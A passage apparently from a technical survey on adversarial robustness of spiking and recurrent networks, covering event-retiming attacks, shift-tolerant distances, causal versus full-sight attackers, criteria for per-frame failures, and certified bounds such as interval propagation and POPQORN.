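| 2,000 events moved | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| 4,000 events moved | 30.9% | 55.6% |
| Each event up to 1 step | 32.3% | 40.6% |

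The defence helps only against larger attacks. Under small ones, the ordinary network remains more accurate because its accuracy without an attack is much higher. Adversarial training against changes in value also gave some protection against retiming. Averaged over nine retiming budgets, the attack's success rate was about 51% for the ordinary network, 31% to 37% after training against changes in value, and 20% to 28% after training against retiming.

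Filters did not solve the problem either. Averaging each frame of zeros and ones with its neighbours in time reduced VGGSNN's clean accuracy to 56.3%, and an attack that moved 4,000 events still succeeded on 68.5% of the inputs the network classified correctly. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut the success rate to 3.0%, but also cut clean accuracy to 22.9%.

These figures are for filters that were always on. Yu and colleagues also applied the filters at random, but those results are hard to interpret. When they applied time averaging to only a tenth of inputs, the success rate of PDSG-SDA reportedly fell from 100% to 35.5%, although nine tenths of the attacked inputs should have reached the network unfiltered. The filter may have acted on single frames instead of whole inputs. It is therefore uncertain whether retiming survives light filtering better than adding and deleting events.

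### Trying every one-bin move

If the budget is small enough, one can test every allowed change. An October 2026 audit, *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, did this for a network that recognises 35 spoken commands. The input records the number of events in each of 140 frequency channels and each 5-millisecond bin. Each test moved a single event in one of 100 recordings to the previous or next bin in the same channel. The event could join others already in that bin, which the threat model of Yu and colleagues does not allow. Testing every such move took 725,070 runs of the network.

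The label changed in 25,820 runs, or 3.6%. In 5,157 of these a correct label became wrong, in 9,031 a wrong label became correct, and in the other 11,632 one wrong label replaced another. The network was right on 84 of the 100 unchanged recordings. With one randomly chosen move per recording, its expected accuracy rises from 84.00% to 84.54%, because more moves correct a wrong label than make a correct one wrong.

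Thirteen of the 84 correctly classified recordings have at least one harmful move, so an attacker who can choose the move reduces accuracy to 71%, even though the average shows no harm from moving one event. Five recordings account for 93% of the harmful moves, while another has only one among 6,941 moves.

The audit therefore recommends reporting how many inputs have any harmful neighbour, and how common and concentrated the harmful moves are. The first figure corresponds to the definition of adversarial robustness, while average accuracy describes random jitter. The choice of measure matters when comparing two smaller speech networks, whose overall accuracies were almost equal at 72.3% and 72.5%. The second network changed its label in 5.2 times as many runs as the first, but it was correct under every one-event move for 70 recordings, compared with 67.

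Searches that tested fewer moves missed some of the 13 vulnerable recordings. Testing 100 random moves for each correctly classified recording would find 7.6 of the 13 on average. Ranking the moves by gradient and testing the top 100 found seven, and testing the top 1,000 found eleven. Finding all 13 with this ranking would require testing 73% of all moves. An ordinary attack would therefore have overestimated robustness even in this very small search space.

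The audit also found that the software mixed information between recordings processed together. Reversing the order of the recordings within each group changed 531 of 9,981 labels. Robustness is not well defined if an input's label depends on the other inputs in its group, so the audit ran each recording alone. Its figures cover one trained network and 100 recordings, and do not show what happens when several events move.

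### Finite sets of shifts

*Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) also tested every allowed shift, but stopped at the first harmful one. In its networks, each pixel of an image sends exactly one pulse, and brighter pixels send theirs earlier. The output unit that fires first determines the label. The budget Δ limits the total shift, so it matches Yu and colleagues' second budget with one event per line.

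The set of allowed inputs is finite. For a 784-pixel image, there are at most 1,568 ways to move one pulse by one step. A summed shift of up to two allows at most 1.23 million altered inputs, and a summed shift of up to three allows at most about 644 million.

For small budgets, running the network on every altered input was much faster than using a solver. With 20 hidden units, five time steps and Δ = 1, the Z3 solver took about 17,000 seconds on average to prove an MNIST image robust, while the direct search took 0.17 seconds. Both methods found 12 of 14 images robust. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, both found five of 14 robust.

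The direct search also worked with 512 hidden units and 256 time steps. It took about five seconds per image for Δ = 1 and 29 minutes for Δ = 2, and found all 14 MNIST images robust in both cases. At the same speed, Δ = 3 would take days.

The procedure as printed lists only shifts that add up to exactly Δ. Proving robustness for every summed shift up to two therefore requires running it with Δ = 1 and again with Δ = 2. Seong and colleagues report both runs for their larger networks.

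In this encoding, a change in timing is also a change in brightness. Moving a pulse by one step corresponds to changing one pixel by about one grey level when the encoding has 256 steps, and by a quarter of the brightness range when it has five. The same Δ therefore allows much smaller changes in brightness when the steps are finer. This may be why the number of images that failed at Δ = 1 fell from three with 64 steps to one with 128 and none with 192 or 256.

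### Distances that tolerate shifts

Instead of listing the allowed shifts, one can measure a perturbation with a distance that stays small when events move slightly. Dynamic time warping is a common choice for time series. It pairs every step of one sequence with one or more steps of the other, without going backwards, and adds up the differences between paired values. The distance is the smallest total that any such pairing gives. For sequences a and b, it can be computed step by step:

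D(i, j) = |a_i − b_j| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1))

Here D(i, j) is the distance between the first i steps of a and the first j steps of b. For a = (0, 1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1, 0), we can pair the first 0 of a with the first two 0s of b, the 1 with the 1, and the last two 0s of a with the last 0 of b. All paired values are equal, so the distance is 0, while the sum norm of the difference a − b is 2.

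Warping can also hide an added event. The distance between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) is also 0, because the single 1 in the first sequence can be paired with both 1s in the second. Since all pixels of a frame share one pairing, warping can cancel a delay of the whole recording but not of one pixel alone. If two pixels each have an event at step 2 and only one event moves to step 3, the distance is 2, the same as in the sum norm.

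The Victor–Purpura distance, which the speech audit mentions for comparison, works on individual events. Inserting or deleting an event adds 1 to the distance, and moving one adds q per unit of time. If q is 0.25 per step, moving an event by three steps adds 0.75. Beyond eight steps, deleting the event and inserting a new one gives a smaller total.

Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, looked for a distance suited to spiking units. They wanted small delays to count as small however many events there are, which rules out the Euclidean norm. Their choice is the Alexiewicz norm, named after an earlier norm for functions. For a perturbation d on one line, it is

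‖d‖_A = max over t of |d_t + λ · d_{t−1} + ... + λ^{t−1} · d_1|

This norm is the largest absolute potential that the perturbation alone would build up in a leaky unit that never fires. Without leak (λ = 1), it is the largest absolute running total. Suppose a line has events at steps 2 and 5, and both arrive one step late. The perturbation is −1, +1, 0, −1, +1 from step 2 onwards, and its running total is −1, 0, 0, −1, 0. The norm is 1, and it would still be 1 if a thousand events each arrived one step late.

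The next table applies the four distances to a line of twelve steps with events at steps 2, 5 and 8. There is no leak, and the penalty is 0.25 per step.

| Change | Sum norm | Time warping | Victor–Purpura | Alexiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three events one step later | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Last event three steps later | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| One event added at step 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three events deleted | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

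In the sum norm, delaying the signal by one step is twice as large a change as deleting it entirely. The other three distances more sensibly treat deletion as the larger change, but none fully replaces the retiming budgets. Time warping and the Alexiewicz norm don't depend on how far the last event moves, and all three distances allow some events to be added or deleted once the budget reaches 1.

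The Alexiewicz norm is useful because it comes with an error bound. Moser and Lunglmayr consider a unit with threshold θ that can send positive and negative pulses. When it fires, it sends the largest multiple of θ contained in its potential and keeps the remainder. They prove that its output stays within θ of its input in this norm. If two inputs are D apart, their outputs are therefore at most D + 2θ apart: up to θ between the first output and its input, D between the inputs, and up to θ between the second input and its output.

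Suppose the threshold is 1, the weighted input events have size 0.3, and all of them arrive slightly late. The inputs are then 0.3 apart, so the outputs are at most 2.3 apart, however many events there are. Leakage adds a small term that grows with the delay. For a unit without leak, Moser and Lunglmayr prove a tighter bound, which limits the output difference in this example to a single pulse.

The bound is less useful for whole networks because it multiplies the error by the absolute weights at every layer and rounds the result up. If each unit has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, an error of 1 on every input can grow to 10 after one layer, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, even without leak. The proof also assumes that each unit keeps its remainder after a pulse, so it does not cover units that reset to zero, like those in the earlier examples.

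### Changes in timing that change the meaning

A robustness test assumes that the correct answer stays the same under every allowed change, but retiming can change the correct answer. For example, a bright dot might cross a row of four pixels from left to right, one pixel per step. Each pixel records a positive event when the dot arrives and a negative event one step later, when it leaves. If the dot crosses from right to left, each pixel records the same two events at different times.

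An attacker can turn one recording into the other by moving all eight events. The outer pixels' events move by three steps and the inner pixels' by one, for a summed shift of 16. These moves satisfy every condition of the retiming model, and none exceeds three steps, which was one of the limits Yu and colleagues set on the largest shift in their experiments. If the task is to report the direction of movement, the correct answer differs between the two recordings, so a network should change its answer.

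How much this matters depends on the dataset. The class of an N-MNIST or CIFAR10-DVS recording comes from a still image, so retiming should rarely change the correct label. It is less clear that retiming preserves the label of a gesture. Yu and colleagues saw in their example frames that the main strokes of hands and arms stayed largely intact and that many of the moved events belonged to the background. This suggests that the gestures were still recognisable, although a test with human viewers would be better evidence. Timing also carries information in speech, but moving one event by 5 milliseconds seems unlikely to change the spoken word, so the objection does little to weaken the audit.

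Yan, You and colleagues (2026) prove in *Determinism in the Undetermined* that the final output of certain spiking networks depends only on the total input to each unit, not on its timing or order. The proof requires that the units do not leak, that each can cancel an earlier pulse by sending a negative one, and that the network has no loops. The result applies only to the output after all activity has stopped.

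A unit that can cancel its pulses can keep the same total output when its inputs are reordered. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1 receives +1 and then −1. It sends a pulse after the first input and cancels it after the second, for a total of zero. If −1 arrives first, the potential falls to −1 and returns to 0, so the unit sends nothing and the total is again zero. A unit that could not cancel its pulse would send one in the first case and none in the second.

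The result can fail when the network has loops. Yan and colleagues give an example in which one unit excites two others that inhibit each other. The network can settle with either of these two units active, and which one stays active can depend on which fires first.

A network that meets the conditions is robust to retiming under any of the three budgets, however large, because retiming leaves the total on every line unchanged. It remains vulnerable to added and deleted events. It also gives the same answer whichever way the dot moves, so it cannot do a task that depends on the order of events. This may not matter for classifying still images, but for a task that depends on motion, the retiming budget must be smaller than the shifts that turn one class into another.

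## What the attacker knows, and what counts as a wrong answer

The retiming attacks in the previous section all started from a complete recording. An attacker who interferes with a live signal has to alter each frame before the next one arrives, which can make the same budget less dangerous. The result of a test also depends on which output has to be wrong. A network that labels every frame can make a brief mistake in the middle of a sequence and still give the right label at the end.

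### Full-sight and causal attackers

A full-sight attacker knows all of x_1, ..., x_T before choosing any part of d. The network is safe from this attacker on the sequence x if

g(f(x + d)) = g(f(x)) for every d in D

This is the general condition from the first section. A causal attacker follows a rule π that computes each change from the frames that have arrived so far:

d_t = π_t(x_1, ..., x_t)

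Write π(x) for the whole perturbation that the rule produces for x, which must lie in D. The network is safe from this rule on x if

g(f(x + π(x))) = g(f(x))

Safety from the full-sight attacker implies safety from every causal rule with the same D and g, because any such rule produces a perturbation in D, and the full-sight condition covers every perturbation in D.

The reverse fails only when one rule must handle several sequences. For a single fixed sequence there is no difference, because a rule need not depend on what has been observed. If some d in D changes the answer for x, the rule that always applies d also changes it.

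Suppose a sequence has two frames with one number each, and the network answers "yes" if 1 + x_1 · x_2 is positive. The clean sequences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which are equally common, and the attacker may change each frame by at most 1. Both clean sequences score 1. A full-sight attacker can fool the network on both by changing the first to (−1, 2) and the second to (1, −2), which each score −1. A causal attacker sees a 0 first in either case, so it has to guess the sign of the second frame. It cannot recover from a wrong guess, because a change of 1 cannot reverse that sign. The network's robust accuracy is 0% against the full-sight attacker and 50% against the best causal attacker.

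Robustness to causal attackers is therefore a property of a network and a collection of sequences together. Assuming that the attacker cannot see future inputs does not help certify a single sequence.

Some definitions restrict the attacker further. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) allows for a delay of s steps while the attacker computes and emits the perturbation, so d_t may depend only on x_1 to x_{t−s−1}. Even without a delay, the attacker has not seen the frame it is about to alter. As the sequence proceeds, the attacker has seen more frames but has fewer left to change. Gong and colleagues compute attacks on many example sequences with every frame visible, then train a recurrent network to imitate those attacks using only the frames seen so far.

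Under a frame-count bound, a causal attacker must also decide whether to attack each frame before seeing later ones. Mladenovic, Bose and Berard (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to the k-secretary problem, in which an employer who wants to hire the best k candidates interviews them one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. Their stream consists of separate inputs to a classifier, but the frames of one sequence pose the same difficulty. *INTARG* (2026), an attack on forecasting systems, changes the incoming data only when the forecaster's confidence exceeds a threshold.

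### An attack that looks only at the present

Deka and colleagues need only the current frame and the network's current state. They choose a function V of the state that falls as the network approaches the correct answer, and perturb each frame so as to raise it:

d_t = ε · sign(J_t · ∇V)

Here ∇V is the direction of change in the state that raises V fastest, and J_t describes how each value of the current frame affects the state. This amounts to repeating Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack at every frame, aimed at the state. Earlier perturbations influence later ones because they change the state. The computation per frame does not grow with the length of the sequence.

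In the main image test, a simple recurrent network with 56 state values read MNIST digits one 28-pixel row at a time. The attacker had to perturb each row without knowing the rows below it. The table gives the accuracy on 10,000 test images.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

At a budget of 0.3, the network does about as well as guessing among ten digits, so foresight is not necessary for a strong attack on it. Deka and colleagues did not run a full-sight attack on the digits, so it is unknown how much foresight would add at the smaller budgets.

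Their only such comparison uses a single signal from a toy task, recognising sine waves with a period between 5 and 6. With a limit of 0.15, the step-by-step attack and one optimised over the whole signal both produced the wrong class with more than 94% confidence, and their perturbations changed sign at nearly the same moments. This result doesn't establish how much the attacks differ in general, because it comes from one signal that both defeat easily.

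The paper also proves that a suitable perturbation drives the perturbed and clean states steadily apart if the network's weights meet a certain condition. For a simple tanh network, it works this condition out as

cosh²(z_i) + (sum of |U_ij| over all j ≠ i) < U_ii

for every unit i and every possible state, where U_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i and z_i is the total input to unit i. No weights satisfy it. Some state always makes z_i at least as large in size as U_ii, and cosh²(u) is at least 1 + u², which is greater than u. This is to be expected, since the states of a tanh network stay between −1 and 1 and cannot move apart indefinitely. The digit results therefore stand as an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

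### Forecasting the frames to come

A causal attacker can make up for missing frames by predicting them. Joe, Shin and Hamm, in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022), built such an attack on networks that give an output at every step. It repeats the following procedure for each frame:

1. A second recurrent network, trained on example sequences, predicts the next K frames.
2. An iterated gradient attack optimises the perturbations of the current frame and the K predicted frames together.
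3. The attacker applies only the perturbation of the current frame, discards the others and waits for the next real frame.

The plan accounts for the effect of d_t on later outputs, which a short-sighted attack ignores. Joe and colleagues compared four attackers with the same limit on each value. The greedy attacker considers only the current output, the clairvoyant attacker knows the real future, and the predictive attacker uses forecasts. The fourth replaces the forecasts with frames drawn at random from past data. They measured success as the share of time steps at which the network gave the label the attacker wanted.

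At the largest budgets tested, the predictive attack achieved on average 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success and 138% of the greedy attack's. The attack with random frames achieved 93% of the predictive attack's success. Relative to the clairvoyant attack, these averages put the greedy attack at about 71% and the attack with random frames at about 91%. Most of the benefit of planning ahead therefore came from accounting for the network's memory, and much less came from knowing what would happen next.

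The 98% depends on sequences that are easy to forecast. One task used only the MNIST digits 3 and 8, read column by column, and Joe and colleagues note that each column is almost identical to the one before. They also tested poorer forecasts by mixing 40% random noise into the predicted frames. On the digits, the attack's success rate fell only from 66% to 64%, still above the greedy attack's 56%. But when the task was to recognise people from their body acceleration, it fell from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%. Looking further ahead also made the attack less successful once the forecasts became unreliable.

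The clairvoyant attack uses the same kind of gradient search, so it can also miss better perturbations and does not give a true maximum. The comparison measures how much less effective this search method is when the attacker doesn't know the future.

A live attack must also keep up with the input. The predictive attack took 0.03 seconds per step on hospital records, which arrive hourly, but 0.25 seconds per camera frame on a driving network, where a new frame usually arrives every 0.03 seconds. Gong and colleagues' imitation method avoids the predictive attack's search. In a test where only the last output had to be wrong, it achieved 24% to 94% of the full-sight attack's success, depending on the task, compared with 88% to 100% for the predictive attack.

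In these experiments, not knowing the network's weights hurt the attacker more than not knowing future inputs. When the attacker knew only the architecture and computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy, success on the classification tasks averaged 63% of its level with the real weights.

Joe and colleagues doubt that adversarial training on fixed-length sequences would protect a network that runs for longer, because errors in its state would keep accumulating. They did not test this. The accumulated error can stay bounded if the network's state fades. In the one-value example with 90% retention, the accumulated effect never exceeds 10 ε, however long the attack lasts.

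### Five criteria for failure

Let y_t be the network's label at step t without an attack and y'_t its label under attack. Suppose the sequence has eight steps and the clean labels are all A, which is correct. Under attack, the labels become

A A B B B A A A

The next table applies five criteria to this sequence.

| Criterion | The attack succeeds if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | y'_8 ≠ y_8 | Network passes |
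| Majority vote | the most frequent label changes | Network passes, 5 to 3 |
| Any step | y'_t ≠ y_t for at least one t | Network fails |
| Whole window, steps 3 to 5 | y'_t ≠ y_t for every t in the window | Network fails |
| Unstable output | the label changes more than once over time | Network fails, with 2 changes |

The final label suits a network that processes a whole spoken command before it outputs a label, and the sigma-delta experiments use the majority vote. Neither is adequate for a network that steers a car, because three wrong outputs in a row can cause an accident even if the next three are right. The any-step criterion is the strictest of the first four. If no allowed perturbation changes any label, then the final label, the vote and the labels in every window also stay the same, and the output is as stable as it was without the perturbation.

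The window criterion becomes harder for the attacker as the window grows. In the example, the network passes if the window covers steps 3 to 6, because the label at step 6 is right. This kind of requirement allows short errors but not long ones.

Joe and colleagues obtain several of these criteria from one formula. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each step, where a loss is small if the output at that step is the one the attacker wants:

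γ_1 · L_1 + γ_2 · L_2 + ... + γ_T · L_T

An attack on the final label sets every weight but the last to zero. In an attack on a window, the steps inside the window get a weight of 1 and a wrong target label. The steps outside it get a positive weight of at most 1 and the correct label as their target, so that nobody notices the attack too early. In the experiments, attacks that gave the outside steps no weight caused errors before the window began. Perturbing the early frames is still useful to the attacker, because it can prepare the network's state for the window.

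They also define a surprise attack, which maximises the difference between the largest error and the average error. For a steering network, this produces a sudden swerve instead of a gradual drift. At a limit of 0.08, the surprise version of the predictive attack made that difference about 2.09 times as large as the ordinary version did.

A criterion must also specify whether any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Deka and colleagues attacked a network that recognises six activities from motion sensors, and made it mislabel 88.71% of walking signals. The attack never made the network label walking as lying down, but it always made it label standing as sitting. A particular sequence of wrong labels is harder still to produce. Joe and colleagues found that attack success on their classification tasks tended to fall as the target label switched more often.

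### Errors that persist across sliding windows

A network without memory can also make lasting errors if its successive inputs overlap. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues study such a case at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026). Bent crystals steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber, but only at the right angle. To find this angle, operators rotate a crystal while two monitors record particle losses. A convolutional network classifies the most recent stretch of the two signals, called a window, as "channeling" (the right angle), "partial well" (an inferior angle), or "no channeling". Each new measurement moves the window forward by one sample.

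The threat model reflects how noise arises in the monitors. Fluctuations of the beam affect both signals together, while electronic noise affects each separately. The perturbation of signal c at time t is

d_t[c] = a_c · u_t + b_c · v_t[c]

where u_t and v_t[c] lie between −1 and 1. In the main tests, a_c is 0.10 and b_c is 0.02 times the signal's standard deviation in the window.

Attacking each window separately would ignore the overlap. With windows of three samples, sample 3 belongs to the windows (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5). Separate attacks might raise it in the first window and lower it in the second, which no single signal can do. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that meets two conditions:

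- The perturbation of each window stays within the budget and changes the window's label.
- Consecutive windows agree on every sample they share.

They call the sequence smooth if the class probabilities change little from one window to the next. They call it maximal if no allowed perturbation of the next sample would also change the next window's label. A maximal sequence need not be the longest possible, because different perturbations of the earlier samples might have let it continue. A maximal sequence of length 1 counts as spurious.

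Checking whether a sequence is maximal means proving that the next window is robust. Fink and colleagues point out that such proofs are computationally hard in general, but that doesn't show this check is hard, because the earlier samples are already fixed and the attacker can choose only two new numbers, one per signal.

To build an adversarial sequence, the attacker optimises one perturbation of the whole recording so that as many windows as possible in a chosen range get the wrong label. All windows come from the same altered signal, so they are automatically consistent with one another. The attacker has full sight of the recording, because the optimisation uses all of it.

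Fink and colleagues tried this on one recording, targeting windows 190 to 205. The label changed from "channeling" to "partial well" in all of them, and the probabilities changed smoothly. Such an error could make an operator miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan. This shows that persistent errors are possible, but not how common they are. Windows can hold up to 630 samples, so the first and last of the sixteen may share nearly all their data. If they do, it is unsurprising that one perturbation works for all of them.

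The study's other numbers are for single windows. The table gives the accuracy on 296 test windows without an attack, then the share of windows whose label the attack failed to change. "Fine-tuned" means the network after further training on attacked windows.

| Shared and separate noise limits | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
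| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Measured robustness depends heavily on where the attacker enters the system. The software rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and fills short windows with zeros before passing them to the network. An attack that altered the rescaled values directly seemed to leave only 9.5% of windows robust, but most of the altered windows could not have come from any allowed change to the measured signals. When Fink and colleagues counted only valid alterations that changed the label, 76.7% of windows were robust.

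### Stable outputs can be wrong

Smooth probabilities made the collimator attack more plausible, which shows that stability is no guarantee of correctness. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, define the two separately for networks that process video frame by frame. Stability is the negative average change between successive outputs:

S = −E[dist(f(x_1), f(x_2)) + ... + dist(f(x_{T−1}), f(x_T))]

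E is the average over a collection of videos, and dist measures the difference between two outputs. S is at most 0, and it equals 0 if the output never changes. For correctness, Dutson and colleagues compare each output with the right answer y*_t, using frames x'_t that contain faults such as noise or rain:

R = −E[dist(f(x'_1), y*_1) + ... + dist(f(x'_T), y*_T)]

To apply these measures to labels, let dist be 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. If the right label is A throughout, the sequence AABBBAAA has two changes and three errors. BBBBBBBB is perfectly stable, with no changes, but has eight errors. If the scene changes halfway and the right labels are AAAABBBB, a correct network has to change its output once.

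Dutson and colleagues train small additional modules to reduce the sum of the errors and λ times the changes between consecutive outputs. They prove that the right answers minimise this sum if λ is below 1/2. For example, if the right outputs for three frames are 0, 1 and 0, giving them adds 2λ to the sum for the two changes, while answering 0 throughout adds 1 for the error in the middle. The wrong answer therefore gives a smaller sum once λ exceeds 1/2. If λ exceeds T − 1, where T is the number of frames, repeating the first output throughout gives the smallest sum. Their experiments confirmed this, as training on eight-frame clips with λ = 8 made the output practically constant.

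With a moderate λ of 0.2, stability and accuracy usually, but not always, improved together. When a tenth of the frames were blank, the modules reduced the instability of a noise-removal network from 113.5 to 20.56, but image quality also fell, from 33.42 to 27.34 decibels (higher is better). Dutson and colleagues consider the 33.42 deceptive because an average over frames doesn't show how jarring the blank frames look. For a network that estimates distances, the modules improved both stability and accuracy under the same fault.

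These are averages over random faults. An adversarial definition of stability would instead limit the number or size of output changes under the worst perturbation in D. It would need a separate correctness condition, because otherwise a network that always gives the same answer would pass.

### Which frame changes and which output suffers

When a network gives one output per frame, a threat model should state separately which frames the attacker may change and which outputs the attacker wants to corrupt. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) tests these two choices on networks that compare an earlier and a later satellite or aerial image of the same place and mark where the land cover has changed. For the changed areas, one output gives the type of land cover before the change and another gives the type afterwards.

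The attacker knows the weights and may change each pixel of an accessible image by at most 2/255. If both images are accessible, each has its own budget. The table shows how much the attack reduced each output's score, relative to its clean score. The ranges cover six networks, with results averaged over four datasets.

| Images changed | Outputs targeted | Loss, earlier output | Loss, later output |
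|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Both | 84–91% | 30–59% |
| Later | Both | 25–58% | 82–89% |
| Both | Earlier | 90–96% | 42–71% |
| Both | Later | 44–71% | 89–95% |
| Both | Both | 86–91% | 84–90% |

An unchanged image can still get a badly wrong output. Perturbing the later image can even corrupt the output for the earlier one, because these networks process both images before producing any output. But in a recurrent network that produces an output at every step, a change to frame 2 cannot affect the output at step 1.

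The attacks that perturbed a single image targeted both images' outputs, so the damage to the other image's output was partly deliberate. The study did not test attacks that perturbed one image and targeted only the other's output, which would show how well an attacker can affect the output for a frame they cannot perturb.

The choice of output also changes how robust a network appears under the same attack. When the attacker changed both images and targeted both land-cover outputs, their combined score fell by 85% to 90%, but the score for locating the changed areas fell by only 23% to 32%. An attack aimed at the location map reduced its score by 70% to 86%, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the map was robust.

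## Which definition implies which, and what can be proved

Most of the definitions so far differ in D, the set of perturbations they allow. If one such set, A, contains another, B, a proof of robustness under A also covers B. If A does not contain B, some perturbation d lies in B but not in A, and a classifier whose output changes only at x + d is robust under A but not under B. So one of these definitions implies another for all networks exactly when its set contains the other's, although more implications may hold for a particular kind of network.

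### Implications and counterexamples

Suppose we measure the change to each frame by its Euclidean norm and give every budget the same value ε. The norm inequalities from earlier then put four definitions in order:

every frame by up to ε ⇒ Euclidean total of ε ⇒ summed total of ε ⇒ one frame by up to ε

Each guarantee implies all those to its right. A guarantee that holds when every frame can be perturbed up to a given limit also holds when only a bounded number of frames can be perturbed up to that limit, and when the perturbation must also change smoothly over time.

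The next table gives counterexamples to implications that fail. "Integrator" means the one-value network h_t = 0.9 · h_{t−1} + x_t with T = 20. The margin is the distance from its last state on the clean input to the decision threshold.

| A guarantee for | Does not cover | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One frame by up to ε | Summed total of ε | "Yes" if 1 + x_1 · x_2 > 0, clean input (0, 0), ε = 3 |
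| Summed total of ε | Euclidean total of ε | Integrator, margin 2 ε |
| Euclidean total of ε | Four frames by up to ε each | Integrator, margin 3 ε |
| Four frames by up to ε each | Every frame by up to ε | Integrator, margin 5 ε |
| Four frames by up to ε each | Summed or Euclidean total of ε | "No" if at least five frames differ from zero, clean input all zeros |
| Moving one event by one step | Adding one event | Integrator, margin 0.5 |
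| Every frame by up to 0.005 | Moving one event by one step | Integrator, margin 0.05 |

In the first row, changing one frame leaves the product at zero, so the answer stays "yes". Changing the frames to 1.5 and −1.5 uses the same summed budget of 3 and gives 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. No such counterexample exists for the integrator, because its last state depends linearly on the frames. An attacker with a summed budget can therefore do no better than use all of it on the most influential frame.

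A move changes two entries by 1 each. A guarantee against changes of up to 1 in any two frames therefore covers one move, as does a guarantee against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to √2 or absolute values that sum to at most 2.

### The integrator under each budget

Changing frame t by δ moves the integrator's last state by 0.9^(20−t) δ. The table adds frame-count and retiming budgets to the budgets compared earlier.

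| Allowed change | Largest effect on the last state | The attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| One frame by up to ε | ε | Change frame 20 |
| Four frames by up to ε each | 3.44 ε | Change frames 17 to 20 by ε |
| Every frame by up to ε | 8.78 ε | Change all frames by ε |
| Euclidean total of B | 2.28 B | Change frame 20 by 0.44 B and each earlier frame by 90% of the change to the next |
| Summed total of B | B | Change frame 20 by B |
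| One unit event moved by one step | 0.1 | Move an event between frames 19 and 20 |
| Every unit event moved by at most one step | 0.865 | Move events in frames 1 to 19 one step later |

The last row requires an event in each of the first 19 frames and none in frame 20. Moving all 19 events one frame later has the same result as moving one event from frame 1 to frame 20, and it still affects the last state less than adding a single event to frame 20 would.

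One can prove robustness for a small set of perturbations by proving it for a larger set that contains it, but this requires a larger margin than the small set does. For a bound B on the Euclidean total to cover every change of up to ε per frame, B must be √20 · ε, or 4.47 ε. The proof then requires a margin above 10.2 ε instead of 8.78 ε. With a summed total, it requires a margin above 20 ε. The excess is greater for timing changes. Covering one small move by allowing any two frames to change by 1 requires a margin above 1.9, although the move can shift the state by only 0.1.

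### Carrying bounds through time

No formula like this gives the largest effect for a real network, so methods for proving robustness compute an upper bound on it. The simplest method uses intervals. Starting at the first frame, it computes the lowest and highest possible values of each state unit, then uses these ranges to compute the ranges at the next step.

Intervals are exact for the integrator, but they can become useless when units depend on one another. Take a state with two values, a and b, that rotates by 45 degrees at every step:

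a' = (a − b) / √2 and b' = (a + b) / √2

Suppose both values start between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so each range grows by a factor of √2 per step. After 20 steps the calculated range is −1,024 to 1,024. The true range is again −1 to 1, because 20 rotations of 45 degrees make two and a half full turns. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies the favourable case, in which the intervals match the form of the recurrence.

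Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. The POPQORN method of Ko and colleagues uses them as follows:

1. Compute a range for the input of every curved function, such as tanh, at every step.
2. Find two straight lines that enclose the function over that range.
3. Start from a class score and replace each function by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. Repeat this backwards through time until only the input frames remain.
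4. Compute the largest value of the resulting linear expression within the budget.
5. Accept the budget if the lower limit on the correct class's score is at least the upper limit on every other score. A binary search then finds the largest budget that passes.

This is exact for the rotation, which has no curved functions. With tanh, the lines leave a gap, and the gap grows faster than the range. If two parallel lines enclose tanh between −1 and 1 and have the same slope as the line through its end points, they are 0.16 apart vertically. Between −2 and 2, they are 0.57 apart. A wider range at one step produces a looser enclosure, which widens the range at the next step. The bounds therefore tend to loosen as T grows, even if the network becomes no easier to attack.

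The same linear expression can serve several definitions. Let ‖a_t‖ be the Euclidean norm of the weights that it gives to frame t. The largest effect is then:

- for every frame by up to ε: ε times the sum of all ‖a_t‖
- for k frames by up to ε each: ε times the sum of the k largest ‖a_t‖
- for a Euclidean total of B: B · √(‖a_1‖² + ... + ‖a_T‖²)
- for a summed total of B: B times the largest ‖a_t‖

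The formulas are valid as long as the enclosing lines hold for every perturbation considered. Lines computed for the smaller set alone would usually be closer together and give a better bound. For the integrator, ‖a_t‖ is 0.9^(20−t), which gives the values in the table above.

### The gap between proof and attack

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on networks that read each MNIST digit in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For networks with 32 units, the table shows the average budget per pixel that POPQORN certified and the average change that an attack needed. The smallest harmful change lies between the two.

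| Pieces | Simple network, certified | Simple network, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

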